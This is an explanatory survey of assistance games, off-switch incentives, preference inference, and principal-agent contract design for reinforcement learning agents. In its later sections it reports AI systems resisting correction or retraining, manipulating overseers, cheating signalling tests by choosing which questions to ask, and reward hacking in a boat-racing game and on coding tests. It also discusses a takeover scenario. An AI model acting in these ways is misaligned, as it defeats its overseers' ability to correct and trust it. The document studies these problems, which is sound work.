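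The argument weakens if the human makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which beats acting at once only if e is below one third. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes. If it is 99% sure the action is good, it will wait only if she chooses wrongly less than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so putting an off switch within the toddler's reach would be a bad idea.

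They also give a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C),

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of π, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The term on the left increases with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the value of the action. The term on the right is what her interventions would cost if they were as random as lightning.

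In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first sends information about her preferences, which the robot uses to estimate them. If she is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty does not guarantee this, as the earlier example shows when e is above one third.

A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. The incentive to wait also disappears as the robot becomes certain about U, whether or not it is right. In the model, the robot can learn more about U only from the human's decision. A robot that could learn about U by itself might disable the switch, investigate and then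 decide.

### Telling goals from mistakes

All these methods need a model of how the principal's goals lead to her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of behaviour can establish this model. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all her biases. Someone who always walks round lava may want to avoid it and plan well, or may want to walk into it and plan as badly as possible. Both descriptions predict the same actions in every situation, so further observation can't show which is correct.

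The formula for inverse reward design has the same ambiguity. Reversing the signs of both β and w leaves every probability P(ν | w) unchanged, so a skilled designer with one goal looks exactly like a perverse designer with the opposite goal. The method can tell them apart only because it assumes that β is positive.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to this length. Some useless explanations are even shorter, such as one in which the person has no goals and follows the rule that describes her behaviour. A realistic explanation has to include her biases in detail. For example, people in one experiment offered different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits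 of their social security numbers, and a full explanation would have to specify how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine.

The claim that realistic explanations are more complex rests on informal arguments, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. But the reversed goal alone shows that a preference for simplicity doesn't solve the problem.

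Armstrong and Mindermann answer their own objection by pointing out that people routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, and call these normative assumptions. A designer can build in such assumptions. The assumption that people are not perverse is easy to accept, but assumptions about particular biases are harder to get right, and observing more behaviour will not necessarily reveal an error in them.

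The thesis has an example of such an error. A woman on a weekly calorie budget usually orders a rich coffee, but chooses a lighter one on days when she expects to eat more. Her robot doesn't know about the budget. Suppose it assumes that she always prefers the same drink but orders the wrong one 20% of the time. If she orders the rich coffee on eight days out of ten, the robot calculates odds of 4⁸ to 4², or 4,096 to 1, that she always prefers it. It then serves rich coffee every day, which is wrong on two days out of ten, even though all her orders were right. If the pattern continues, the robot becomes more confident in its mistake as it gets more data.

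An off switch may not help her, because the robot is more than 99% sure that it knows what she wants and thinks she is wrong 20% of the time. That is ten times the highest error rate at which the equally confident robot in the earlier example would still let itself be switched off. Uncertainty protects the principal only if it covers the ways the robot's model of her could be wrong. The robot would do better if it considered that she might have reasons it can't observe, or if its designer replaced the assumed error rate with a model fitted to human behavior.

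### Building houses in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tried the second remedy in an assistance game where a person builds a house in a version of Minecraft and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier studies. Each correct change to a block adds 1 to the reward and each incorrect change subtracts 1, whoever makes it.

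A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing because most of its early changes were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own changes. This helped a little, but they warn that it could give the assistant a reason to stop the person from building. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the plan from acting on it. A neural network predicts the plan and the person's next action, and the algorithm uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves before choosing one. With a simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of the standard algorithm.

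Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human builder, using recordings of five people. The models that assumed people act almost optimally predicted real actions worst, built much faster than people do, and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation of the recordings with some planning. These results support fitting the human model to data, at least for building houses.

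The table compares the resulting assistant with two trained by imitation, using a simulated person.

| Assistant | Building actions by the person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | |
| Predicts what the person would do | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

In a further test, 16 people each built a house alone and with different assistants. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, the assistant trained to imitate an expert at 1.7, and a human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after a person had removed one or two wrong ones.

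The study does not show that assistance games work better than RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train an RLHF assistant, because people would struggle to judge single moves such as a step to the left. Their imitation assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions with the expert. The game also leaves out the problem of incomplete rewards. During training, every house had an exact plan and the reward counted every block, so the assistant was uncertain which plan the person had but could take for granted that it included everything she cared about.

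For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose a similar game in which one model plays a user with a hidden task, the assistant tries to help over several messages, and another model judges whether the assistant completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions when a request is unclear. It would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, because its reward depends on the judge, which has access to the task. But the judge's score would be the stated reward, and the assistant could still exploit anything the judge missed or the task description left out.

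## Paying an agent that has costs and rewards of its own

In an assistance game, the robot has the person's own reward, and a designer who trains a system can write its reward from scratch. But a principal who relies on another firm's system can only add to the reward it already has. She also has to pay for what she adds, whereas a designer can raise a reward from 1 to 100 for free.

Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe this situation as a principal-agent MDP. In each state s, events follow this order:

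1. The principal offers a contract b, which promises a payment b(o) for each possible outcome o.
2. The agent sees the contract and takes an action a, which the principal can't see.
3. An outcome o occurs, with probabilities that depend on s and a. Both parties see it, and the principal pays b(o).
4. The outcome determines the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states.

The agent gets r(s, a) + b(o), where r is its own reward, negative for a costly action, and b(o) is the principal's payment for outcome o. The principal gets r_P(s, o) − b(o), where r_P is what the outcome is worth to her. Each maximises its total over the whole sequence of states. Payments cannot be negative, a restriction that economists call limited liability.

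### The least payment that works

Ivanov and colleagues give an example in which the agent has two actions. One costs the agent 0.8 and produces a good outcome with probability 0.9. The other is free and produces a good outcome with probability 0.1. A good outcome is worth 14/9 (about 1.56) to the principal, and a bad outcome is worth nothing.

Without payment, the agent takes the free action, and the principal gets 0.1 × 14/9, or about 0.16. Suppose she pays b for a good outcome. The costly action then gives the agent 0.9b − 0.8 and the free one 0.1b, so the agent is willing to take the costly one if b is at least 1. Paying for a bad outcome would only make the free action more attractive. The smallest payment that works is therefore 1, which leaves the principal 0.9 × (14/9 − 1) = 0.5. The paper's appendix gives the same figures, and an expected payoff of 0.1 for the agent.

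If the principal could pay for the action itself, she would pay 0.8 and keep 0.6. She loses 0.1 because the action is hidden. In Holmström's example, the loss arises because the repairman dislikes risk, but this agent cares only about its average income. Here the loss comes from limited liability, which prevents the principal from charging the agent. If she could pay 0.9 for a good outcome and charge 0.1 for a bad one, the agent would break even on average with either action. It would still be willing to take the costly one, and she would keep the full 0.6.

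Limited liability can also prevent worthwhile work. The costly action increases the two parties' combined income whenever a good outcome is worth more than 1. But the principal gains by paying for it only if a good outcome is worth more than 1.125, because she has to give the agent a share.

With more actions and outcomes, the principal can find the cheapest contract for each action by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a linear function under linear constraints. She then chooses the action that leaves her the most after payment.

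Paying slightly too little is worse for her than offering nothing. If she pays 0.99 instead of 1, the agent takes the free action, but she still has to pay when it gets lucky, so she gets only 0.1 × (14/9 − 0.99), or about 0.06.

### Two jobs in a row

The full example has two steps. A good outcome on the first job leads to one state and a bad outcome leads to another, and the agent faces the same choice again in either state. There is no discounting. If the principal pays 1 for each good outcome, she gets 1 in total and the agent gets 0.2.

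The principal could do better by threatening to pay nothing for the second job if the first outcome is bad. A good first outcome would then be worth an extra 0.1 to the agent because it leads to a paid second job, so she could reduce the first payment to 0.9. Her total would rise to about 1.06 and the agent's would fall to 0.1. Ivanov and colleagues put her total at 1.04 because they assume she gets nothing in the state without pay, but the free action still produces a good outcome there one time in ten.

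The principal's threat is not credible unless something binds her to it. After a bad first outcome, she would get 0.5 by paying for the second job and only 0.16 by carrying out the threat. An agent that expected her to give in would not take the costly action for 0.9.

Ivanov and colleagues therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which excludes such threats. In every state, including rarely reached ones, the principal must offer the contract that is best for her from that point on, and the agent must respond in the way that is best for itself. In this example, the principal pays 1 for each job.

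They also argue that threats are risky with learning agents. An agent that takes the costly action still gets a bad first outcome 10% of the time, and an exploring agent will get bad outcomes more often. Each time, carrying out the threat means losing a second job that would have benefited both sides. On average, the threat reduces the two parties' combined income from 1.2 to about 1.16.

### The alternating algorithm

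To find the equilibrium, Ivanov and colleagues alternate between the two parties. Once one party's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary MDP. The algorithm starts with any payment policy and repeats two steps until the payments stop changing:

1. Find the agent's best response to every contract the principal might offer in each state, assuming that she will follow her current policy later.
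2. Find the principal's best payments, assuming that the agent will respond in this way.

Suppose it starts from the policy with the threat. In the first round, the principal decides to pay 1 for the second job after a bad outcome too. She leaves the first payment at 0.9 because the agent's responses still assume that she will carry out the threat. In the second round, the agent expects 0.1 from the second job whatever happens in the first job, so it rejects 0.9. She therefore raises the first payment to 1, and a third round changes nothing.

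Ivanov and colleagues prove that the method needs at most T + 1 rounds to solve a problem with T steps. Each round settles at least one more step, working backwards from the last. The error in the principal's estimated values also shrinks with every round, so stopping early still gives a partly correct answer. The proof requires a fixed number of steps, and the method may never converge when the interaction has no end.

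For larger problems, they replace the exact solutions with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action from experience. The estimates contain errors, and a 1% error in a payment can cost the principal most of her income, as with the 0.99 payment. Their remedy, which they call nudging, is to pay slightly more than the estimated minimum. In the one-job example, each extra 0.01 of payment improves the agent's return from the costly action by 0.008 relative to the free one. If the outcome probabilities of the two actions were closer together, the same protection would require a larger extra payment.

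In tests on random decision trees, with an agent that always made its best response, the principal's learned payments came within 1–2% of the best possible result without nudging. The principal recommended the best action in only about 90% of states, so its mistakes were probably in states that had little effect on the result.

### The Coin Game

The larger experiment has two agents, one red and one blue, which collect coins on a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps. Each agent gets 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other colour. An agent that leaves the other's coin gives up 0.2 and lets the other earn 1, but selfish agents take both kinds. The principal wants to maximise the agents' combined reward while paying them as little as possible. Her payments can depend on what both agents do, and she designs them so that following her recommendation is best for each agent whatever the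 other does.

In training, the agents reached the highest possible combined reward, and the payments came to just over 30% of it. Ivanov and colleagues then held the payment policy fixed and trained new agents from scratch. These agents earned about as much and followed the recommendations in roughly 80–90% of states. A simpler scheme paid out the same total as a constant proportion of the combined reward. It achieved much less, overpaying in some states and underpaying in others. The comparison is good evidence that the learned payments were well targeted.

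The test of the new agents is less conclusive. Ivanov and colleagues could not compute a perfect response in a game this large, so they can't rule out that a better learner would find a profitable way to ignore the recommendations. On a smaller grid, the method needed a form of nudging to work well. The researchers also gave the agents' combined reward ten times the weight of the payments, so the principal had less reason to limit payments than if both had counted equally.

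During training, the principal also had access to the agents' estimates of each action's value, which she needs for the linear program. A firm that operates its own agents can provide these estimates, but a principal who hires another firm's system usually can't see them. She would have to infer them from the agents' behaviour, or train on copies that resemble the real agents closely enough.

### A fixed budget

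*Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal with a fixed budget. Its example is a navigation app that offers drivers coupons for trying less familiar roads. The principal sees the agent's actions and attaches a bonus to each action in each state. The bonuses must be non-negative and add up to at most a budget B. The agent follows the policy that maximises its own reward plus the bonuses. Money left over is worth nothing to the principal, so she maximises her own reward without subtracting the bonuses.

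The following three routes come from one of their examples.

| Route | Reward to the agent | Reward to the principal | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's favourite | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| A compromise | 7 | 3.5 | 1 |
| The principal's favourite | 6 | 5 | 2 |

If these are the only routes, the principal gets 2 with any budget below 1, 3.5 with a budget from 1 up to 2, and 5 with a budget of 2 or more. Ben-Porat and colleagues point out that two almost identical sets of bonuses can give the principal very different results, so the usual methods for two-level problems do not help. At the exact amounts in the table, the principal also depends on the agent to break ties in her favour.

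With many states, the principal has to decide in which ones to pay the agent. Suppose the agent is equally likely to end up in any of three states, and each has an action that the agent will take only if paid. In the first state, the action costs the principal 6 and is worth 7 to her. In each of the others, it costs 5 and is worth 5. With a budget of 10, she should pay for the actions in the second and third states, which are worth 10 together. The action in the first state has the highest ratio of value to cost, but it is worth only 7, and paying for it would leave her with 4, too little to pay for another.

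This is the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited size. Ben-Porat and colleagues use it to prove that finding the best bonuses is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every large case.

They instead find nearly the best bonuses for two kinds of problem. In the first, the states form a tree, so only one path leads to each state, although chance may affect which branch the agent takes. Their STAR algorithm gives the principal at least as much reward as the best solution for a budget of B, but may spend up to (1 + α)B. The principal can choose a small α, but halving it multiplies the bound on the running time by eight. The second kind of problem is deterministic, and paths may meet again after separating. For this kind, the DFAR algorithm tracks which combinations of rewards for the principal and agent are possible. With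 a small extra budget, it comes within a small amount of the best result.

An efficient bonus only just compensates the agent, so the agent is exactly as well off at each state as it would be without bonuses. This lets STAR work backwards from the ends of the branches without recalculating the agent's prospects each time it moves money from one branch to another.

The budget in this model limits what the principal offers, not what she pays. In the example with three states, she has to set aside 10 for the two bonuses but never pays more than 5, because the agent visits only one state. Limiting offers is reasonable if she must guarantee every offer in advance. If she could promise bonuses that she expects not to pay, the same budget would cover more of them. Ben-Porat and colleagues note that their methods also work with a limit on what she pays.

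### Committing to a threat

A principal who can commit in advance can use threats that a subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi et al., 2024) studies what such a principal can achieve. At each step she offers a contract and recommends an action, and both can depend on everything that has happened so far.

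In the two-job example, the second state already shows how the first job turned out. If both outcomes led to the same state, a principal whose contracts depended only on the current state and step could not punish a bad first outcome. She would get 1, while a principal who remembered the outcome could still get 1.06. Bollini and colleagues prove more generally that remembering the past can earn the principal strictly more.

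Bollini and colleagues show that good contracts are harder to compute when they must ignore the past, even though there are far fewer to choose from. Finding the best of these contracts is NP-hard, even if the principal would accept a result within some fixed percentage of the best. When contracts can depend on the past, an algorithm can find, in polynomial time, contracts that come as close as desired to the best result.

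This is possible because the principal can store one number instead of the whole past. This number, called the promise, is the income the agent can expect from now on if it follows her recommendations. In the two-job example, the promise is 0.1 after a good first outcome and 0 after a bad one. At each step, the current state and promise determine the contract, the recommended action and the next promise for each possible outcome. The algorithm rounds the promises to a grid of values and works backwards from the last step.

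Because of the rounding, the agent may gain slightly by ignoring a recommendation. Bollini and colleagues correct this by reducing every payment by a small percentage and adding the same percentage of the principal's reward. Suppose the one-job contract pays 0.99, which makes the costly action worse for the agent by 0.008. Their formula sets the percentage at the square root of this shortfall, about 9%. The payment becomes 0.91 × 0.99 + 0.09 × 14/9, or about 1.04, and the agent takes the costly action. The principal gets 0.46, a little less than the ideal 0.5 but much more than the 0.06 she would get from the original contract. The method works in general because a share of the principal's reward gives the agent a reason to choose actions that are good for her. If the agent still ignores a recommendation, it will do something almost as good for her. The principal also no longer depends on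 how the agent breaks ties.

Whether commitment is realistic depends on the principal. A platform that deals with thousands of agents and publishes its payment rules would damage its reputation by changing those rules retroactively. A client who hires one system for two jobs has a strong incentive to renegotiate, and the agent may too, since both would gain from a paid second job.

### When effort varies smoothly

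In the one-job example, derivatives would mislead the principal, as they did with the fast-or-careful agent that had no entropy bonus, because the agent's behaviour jumps when the payment crosses a threshold. They are more useful when effort varies continuously. In a classic model by Holmström and Milgrom (1987), output equals effort plus random noise, and the agent gets a fixed wage plus a fraction b of output. An effort of a costs it ca²/2, so it chooses a = b/c. Let r measure the agent's dislike of risk and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The best fraction is then

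b = 1/(1 + rcσ²).

If r and c are both 1, the agent should receive 99% of any extra output when σ is 0.1, but only half when σ is 1, because more noise makes its pay riskier.

Galanti and colleagues used this model to test a method meant for contracts that have no such formula. The method follows the hypergradient, with the contract's terms in place of reward parameters, and evaluates each change with the same random draws so that luck doesn't obscure small improvements. They varied r and c from 0.001 to 100 and σ from 0.01 to 1, and report that the method reliably found the known solutions from random starting points. It can also handle bonuses that level off at high output, tournaments between workers, and jobs with several tasks.

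The method needs a differentiable formula for the agent's utility, including its costs and attitude to risk. Like PPA-BRL, it also needs a unique best response. A principal could use it to design pay for a workforce she has already studied, but not to learn an unfamiliar agent's costs.

### Learning what the agent's work costs it

A principal who doesn't know the agent's costs can't calculate the least payment, but she can learn about it from how the agent responds to different offers. Zhang and Parkes (2008) used this approach for a problem they called policy teaching. The principal offers incentives, observes the agent's behaviour and rules out every reward function that would have led it to behave differently. According to Ivanov and colleagues, Zhang and Parkes proved that choosing the best policy to aim for is NP-hard. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009) simplified the task by letting the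 principal name the policy she wants, so that linear programming is enough to find the incentives. Ivanov and colleagues say that work of this kind dealt with at most about a hundred states. Yu and Ho (2022) instead assumed that the agent has limited rationality. Ben-Porat and colleagues explain that this makes the principal's problem continuous.

In the one-job example, the principal can learn the agent's cost quickly by making offers, if she knows the probabilities but not the cost of 0.8, and can see afterwards which action the agent took. She knows that the least payment that gets the agent to take the costly action lies between 0 and 14/9, since she would never pay more than a good outcome is worth. She offers the midpoint, 0.78, and the agent takes the free action. She then offers 1.17, and it takes the costly one. After three more offers, she knows that the least payment is between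 0.97 and 1.02. Each offer halves the range, so after ten it is 0.0015 wide.

If she saw only the outcome, she would learn less from one offer, because the free action sometimes succeeds and the costly one sometimes fails. She could make each offer three times and infer the action from the majority of the outcomes, which would be correct about 97% of the time.

*Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of search into a general method and measures its regret, defined as the principal's total shortfall from the best contract over T rounds. After a million rounds, the average loss per round is about 0.1% of its initial size if regret grows in proportion to √T, and about 1% if it grows in proportion to T^(2/3).

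In their model, payments depend on the next state, and the principal sees the agent's action only after she has paid. This makes learning easier, but the timing is a little odd, because an employer in that position could often delay payment and make it depend on the action. The assumption makes more sense if the principal could not prove in court what the agent did.

The table gives their results, leaving out logarithmic factors and constants.

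| Payment depends on | Number of steps | Agent's costs | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action | One | Unknown | √T |
| The outcome | One | Unknown | T^(2/3) |
| The outcome | One | Known | √T |
| The outcome | Several | Known | √T |

The method in the first row works roughly like the search above. If the principal searches for √T rounds, she can estimate the minimum payments to within about 1/√T. She then adds a margin of that size to her offers so that a small error doesn't make the agent choose another action. Over 10,000 rounds, she loses at most about 100 during the search and another 100 from the margin.

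The second row is harder because she must also learn the probability of each outcome, even for actions she does not want. In the one-job example, suppose she believes the free action succeeds 10% of the time, but the true rate is 15%. She would pay 1, but the smallest payment that works is 0.8/0.75, or about 1.07. To avoid such mistakes, she must let the agent take the free action often enough to measure its results. If she spends n rounds on this, her estimates are off by about 1/√n, and her total loss is roughly n + T/√n. The best n is of order T^(2/3), which gives the regret in the table. Wu and colleagues assume that she already knows, for each action, a contract that would induce it, so she can collect these measurements.

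If she knows the costs, she can avoid most of this sampling. She can use a similar search to find the payments at which the agent switches from one action to another, then use those payments to calculate the difference between the two actions' probabilities.

The last row covers a full sequence of states with an agent that plans ahead, but the principal must know the agent's costs. Treating every complete policy as a single action would give T^(2/3) without that knowledge, but it is of little practical use because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of steps. Even with known costs, the two methods that Wu and colleagues offer for several steps have drawbacks. The first learns from fewer rounds but takes too much computation, while the second is fast but has a bound that can grow exponentially with the number of steps. They leave open whether one method could combine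 the advantages of both.

For planning contracts when everything is known, Wu and colleagues also state a problem of advance commitment, but their algorithm doesn't match it, because it works backwards from the last step and finds the least payment at each one. In the two-job example, the principal gets 1 this way instead of the 1.06 that commitment allows. The algorithm therefore finds the best contract without threats, which is also how Bollini and colleagues classify it.

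### An agent that misleads the learner

Wu and colleagues assume that the agent makes its best response to each contract without considering what the principal will learn from that response. This is realistic for a large platform on which each agent appears once or accounts for a tiny part of the traffic. An agent that deals with the same principal repeatedly has a reason to exaggerate its costs.

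Suppose the agent in the one-job example pretends that its cost is 1 instead of 0.8, and so appears to need a payment of 1.25. It must turn down the second offer, of 1.17, by taking the free action, and so gives up about 0.13 in expected income. The principal concludes that she has to pay more and offers 1.36, which the agent accepts. The agent is already better off than if it had behaved honestly. After five offers, the principal settles on a payment of 1.26 instead of 1.02, and her expected income per round drops from 0.48 to 0.26.

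*Learning to Lead* is designed for an agent of this kind. In each round, the principal announces what she will do in response to each private type the agent might report. The agent makes its report, truthfully or not, the principal acts, and the agent then takes an action she never sees. She observes only the report, the outcome and her own reward. At the start, she doesn't know either party's reward function or how likely each type is. The agent knows all of this, as well as the principal's algorithm.

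To discourage lies, the algorithm makes the principal wait before using what she learns. This works because the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose a lie leaves the agent 0.13 worse off now and 0.22 better off in every round once the principal acts on it. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, the lie stops being worthwhile if she waits 27 rounds. At 99%, she has to wait more than 500 rounds. A lie that barely hurts the agent now may still be worthwhile, so the delay makes the agent only approximately honest. If the agent didn't discount future rewards and the interaction never ended, no delay would be long enough.

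The principal can then treat each report as a choice from a menu. Since she has committed to a response for every report, the agent will choose the report whose response it likes best, which reveals something about its preferences. Only relative preferences affect this choice, so with three possible responses, each type's preferences correspond to an angle on a circle. The algorithm divides the circle into sectors, offers a menu that separates them, and observes which report the agent makes. It then divides the chosen sector again. If each test halves the range, ten tests narrow it from 360 degrees to about a third of a degree. With more responses, each type has several angles, and because the types appear at random, the algorithm must also work out which angles belong to the same type.

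The principal builds a safety margin into her policy to allow for the remaining errors in these estimates, much as in the method of Wu and colleagues. The regret is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. In an earlier model of contracts for agents with hidden types, regret could grow almost in proportion to T, so the principal would hardly improve. *Learning to Lead* attributes its better result to the extra information in the agent's reports.

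The guarantee applies to a repeated game in which each round starts afresh, so the agent's action never changes the state the principal faces next. The agent must also have one clearly best action in each situation, and no two types may have the same relative preferences. The principal in the two-job example has to plan for the second job while choosing the first payment, so the method of Wu and colleagues is closer to what she needs. But that method assumes that she knows the agent's costs from the start and that the agent never tries to mislead her while she learns.

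## How far the economic model describes trained AI systems

In the economic model, an agent that exaggerates its costs gains from the lie because it keeps the extra pay. A policy in training does not keep its reward. After each trial, a typical algorithm multiplies the reward by ∇_θ log π(a | s), the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and adds a small multiple of the result to the policy's parameters, so a slightly different policy takes the next action. Once training ends, the policy may run without any reward.

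### Pay and parameter updates

A worker can turn down a contract that is worse than his other options, so an employer has to offer one that is at least as good. Economists call this requirement the participation constraint. Because of it, Holmström's machine owner has to pay her repairman 1/4 for an effort of 1 even when she can watch him, since he would otherwise lose by working. A policy has no other options and nobody asks for its consent, so its designer doesn't have to compensate it for effort or risk. She can also use negative rewards as freely as positive ones. This removes the two sources of loss in the earlier examples of hidden action, the repairman's dislike of risk and the rule against negative payments. The loss from rewarding the wrong thing remains, so economists' models of workers with several duties describe training better than the repairman model does.

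Another difference is that a worker can read his contract and change his behaviour before he earns anything under it, whereas a policy changes only in response to rewards for actions it has taken. For example, if the fast-or-careful agent starts out almost always fast, it learns to be careful very slowly without an entropy bonus, while a worker who heard that careful work paid more would switch at once.

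### Whether a trained policy pursues reward

The two-level problem assumes that training ends with the best response θ*(ν), but training may produce a policy that does not pursue reward at all. Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy a room by pressing a reward button whenever it puts litter in the bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising litter and moving towards the bin. Later, the robot learns what the button does and can reach it. An agent that maximised reward would stop tidying and press the button. But if the robot never acted to get button presses during training, there was no such tendency for training to strengthen, and the robot may well go on tidying.

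Selecting for high reward does not necessarily produce a system that seeks reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanied the reward. If the bin was the only red object in the room, a robot that puts litter in bins, one that puts it in red things and one that seeks button presses would all have earned the same reward. Similarly, natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, yet people use contraception.

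Convergence theorems guarantee that certain algorithms find the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, but a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. The best response θ*(ν) therefore describes, at most, how the policy behaves under training conditions. The principal's calculation of G(ν, θ*(ν)) can be wrong under other conditions even if it is right under those.

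This argument applies best to policy-gradient methods, which use the reward only to update the policy. The bird studied by Sorg and colleagues planned its moves by calculating how much reward each would bring, so it did pursue reward. Language models are a harder case because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen reasoning about reward from the first update. Cheating on coding tests is ambiguous evidence because a model that copies the expected answers into its code may be pursuing reward or may just have learned to make tests pass.

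A designer who accepts the argument would also choose rewards for the behaviour they teach, rather than to state what is good. The experiment by Singh and colleagues fits this view, because the best reward function for their simulated animal penalised thirst although drinking added nothing to fitness.

### Behaviour that looks like maximisation

The economic model may apply even to an agent that doesn't pursue reward. Economists predict how a repairman will respond to a contract without knowing what he thinks about while he works. Similarly, a designer can ask whether a trained policy behaves as if it maximised its reward, without asking whether it aims to. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the language of incentives in this way. It calls an agent "incentivized" toward a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely,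 and it doesn't assume that the model thinks about rewards.

Researchers can test this weaker claim by comparing the policy's average return with the best return that any known policy achieves. They can also change the reward, train the policy again and measure how its behavior changes. For example, the fast-or-careful agent at a temperature of 1 should be careful 73% of the time instead of 50% when ν rises from 1 to 2.

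Neither test would distinguish the robot that tidies from the robot that seeks button presses, because the two behave alike in training. To tell them apart, researchers have to separate the reward from what usually accompanies it. They could let the robot choose between finishing the task with no reward recorded and recording a reward with the task unfinished. A policy might pass the first two tests and still choose the finished task.

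The as-if version of the model is adequate when a system operates under the conditions it was trained in, as in most experiments with two-level methods. It gives little guidance about how a system will behave in new conditions, which is often when a principal most needs a prediction.

### Weakly and strongly strategic systems

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a designer and an AI system can come into strategic conflict even though the designer chooses the system's goal. When the stated reward differs from what the designer wants, each side can do well by its own standard at the other's expense. They call such systems weakly strategic. One of their examples of a misspecified reward is an OpenAI system that learned a boat-racing game by maximising points. It went round in circles hitting targets and never finished the race, behaviour that required no awareness of its designers.

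A strongly strategic system would rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people to resist correction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take three ideas from economics that might apply to such systems, but stress that nobody knows whether or how these systems will develop.

Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. An agent has less reason to investigate its options if a well-informed principal is likely to overrule it. Suppose a robot can give up 1 unit of reward to find a plan that would bring it 3. If the human overrules half of its plans, searching brings 1.5 on average, which is more than the robot gives up. If she overrules 80%, searching brings only 0.6. She might therefore get more out of the robot by staying uninformed, because she would have no basis for intervening,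 but she would also lack the information she needs to oversee it.

Signalling might help a human to judge whether an AI system shares her goals. In a model by Spence (1973), education identifies able workers, even if it teaches them nothing, because it is easier for them to get than for others. Asking for human input could work the same way. Suppose that a well-aligned robot loses 1 unit of utility by letting a human decide, because she would mostly choose what it would have chosen, and a misaligned robot loses 10. If robots that ask get wider permissions worth 5 units to them, only the aligned robot gains by asking. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a misaligned robot could cheat by asking only about decisions on which it agrees with the human. She would have to look at which questions it asks as well as how many.

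Renegotiation matters when the designer discovers a better reward. Parties to a contract bargain over changes from the position that the old contract gives them. Suppose a robot expects to earn 100 under its old reward, and the new reward would lead to behaviour worth only 60 under the old one. The robot would need compensation worth 40 to accept the change willingly, and it would gain by improving its bargaining position beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest designing the first reward with this "buy-out" in mind. A robot that is uncertain about its goal may accept a change more readily, as in the off-switch game.

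If an AI system could prevent its designer from retraining it, the participation constraint would apply again, because the designer would need the system's consent.

### Ordinary agency costs and AI risk

Researchers disagree about whether agency theory supports fears of an AI catastrophe. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals while people gradually lose control, and in which influence-seeking systems may eventually take over. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this doesn't fit what economists know about agents.

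Hanson's argument starts with agency rent, the amount an agent gets beyond what it needs to do the job. In the one-job example from Ivanov and colleagues, the rent is 0.1 and the principal keeps 0.5. Hanson expects such losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If every cost and value in the example were ten times as large, the rent would be 1 and the principal would keep 5, so she would still be better off. He adds that economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find modest losses. A rich twelve-year-old who needs someone to manage his fortune is not obviously worse off with a cleverer manager. Hanson says that anyone who thinks AI is different should explain why.

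One reply is that these models assume a narrow kind of rationality, in which the agent chooses perfectly from a short list of actions that the principal also knows. The models leave out the actions a more intelligent agent might find that are not on her list. Suppose the agent in the one-job example discovers a third action that is free and always produces the recorded good outcome, but does damage worth 100 to the principal. Under her contract, which pays 1 for a good outcome, the agent gains 1 from the new action instead of 0.1. The principal expected to gain 0.5 but loses about 99.4.

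The loss in this calculation follows from assuming that the principal has overlooked such an action, and its size is whatever number one chooses, so the calculation doesn't show that such actions exist. Economists have few models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, so the literature offers little evidence either way about this case. That answers Hanson's appeal to modest losses, but it doesn't supply the positive argument he asks for.

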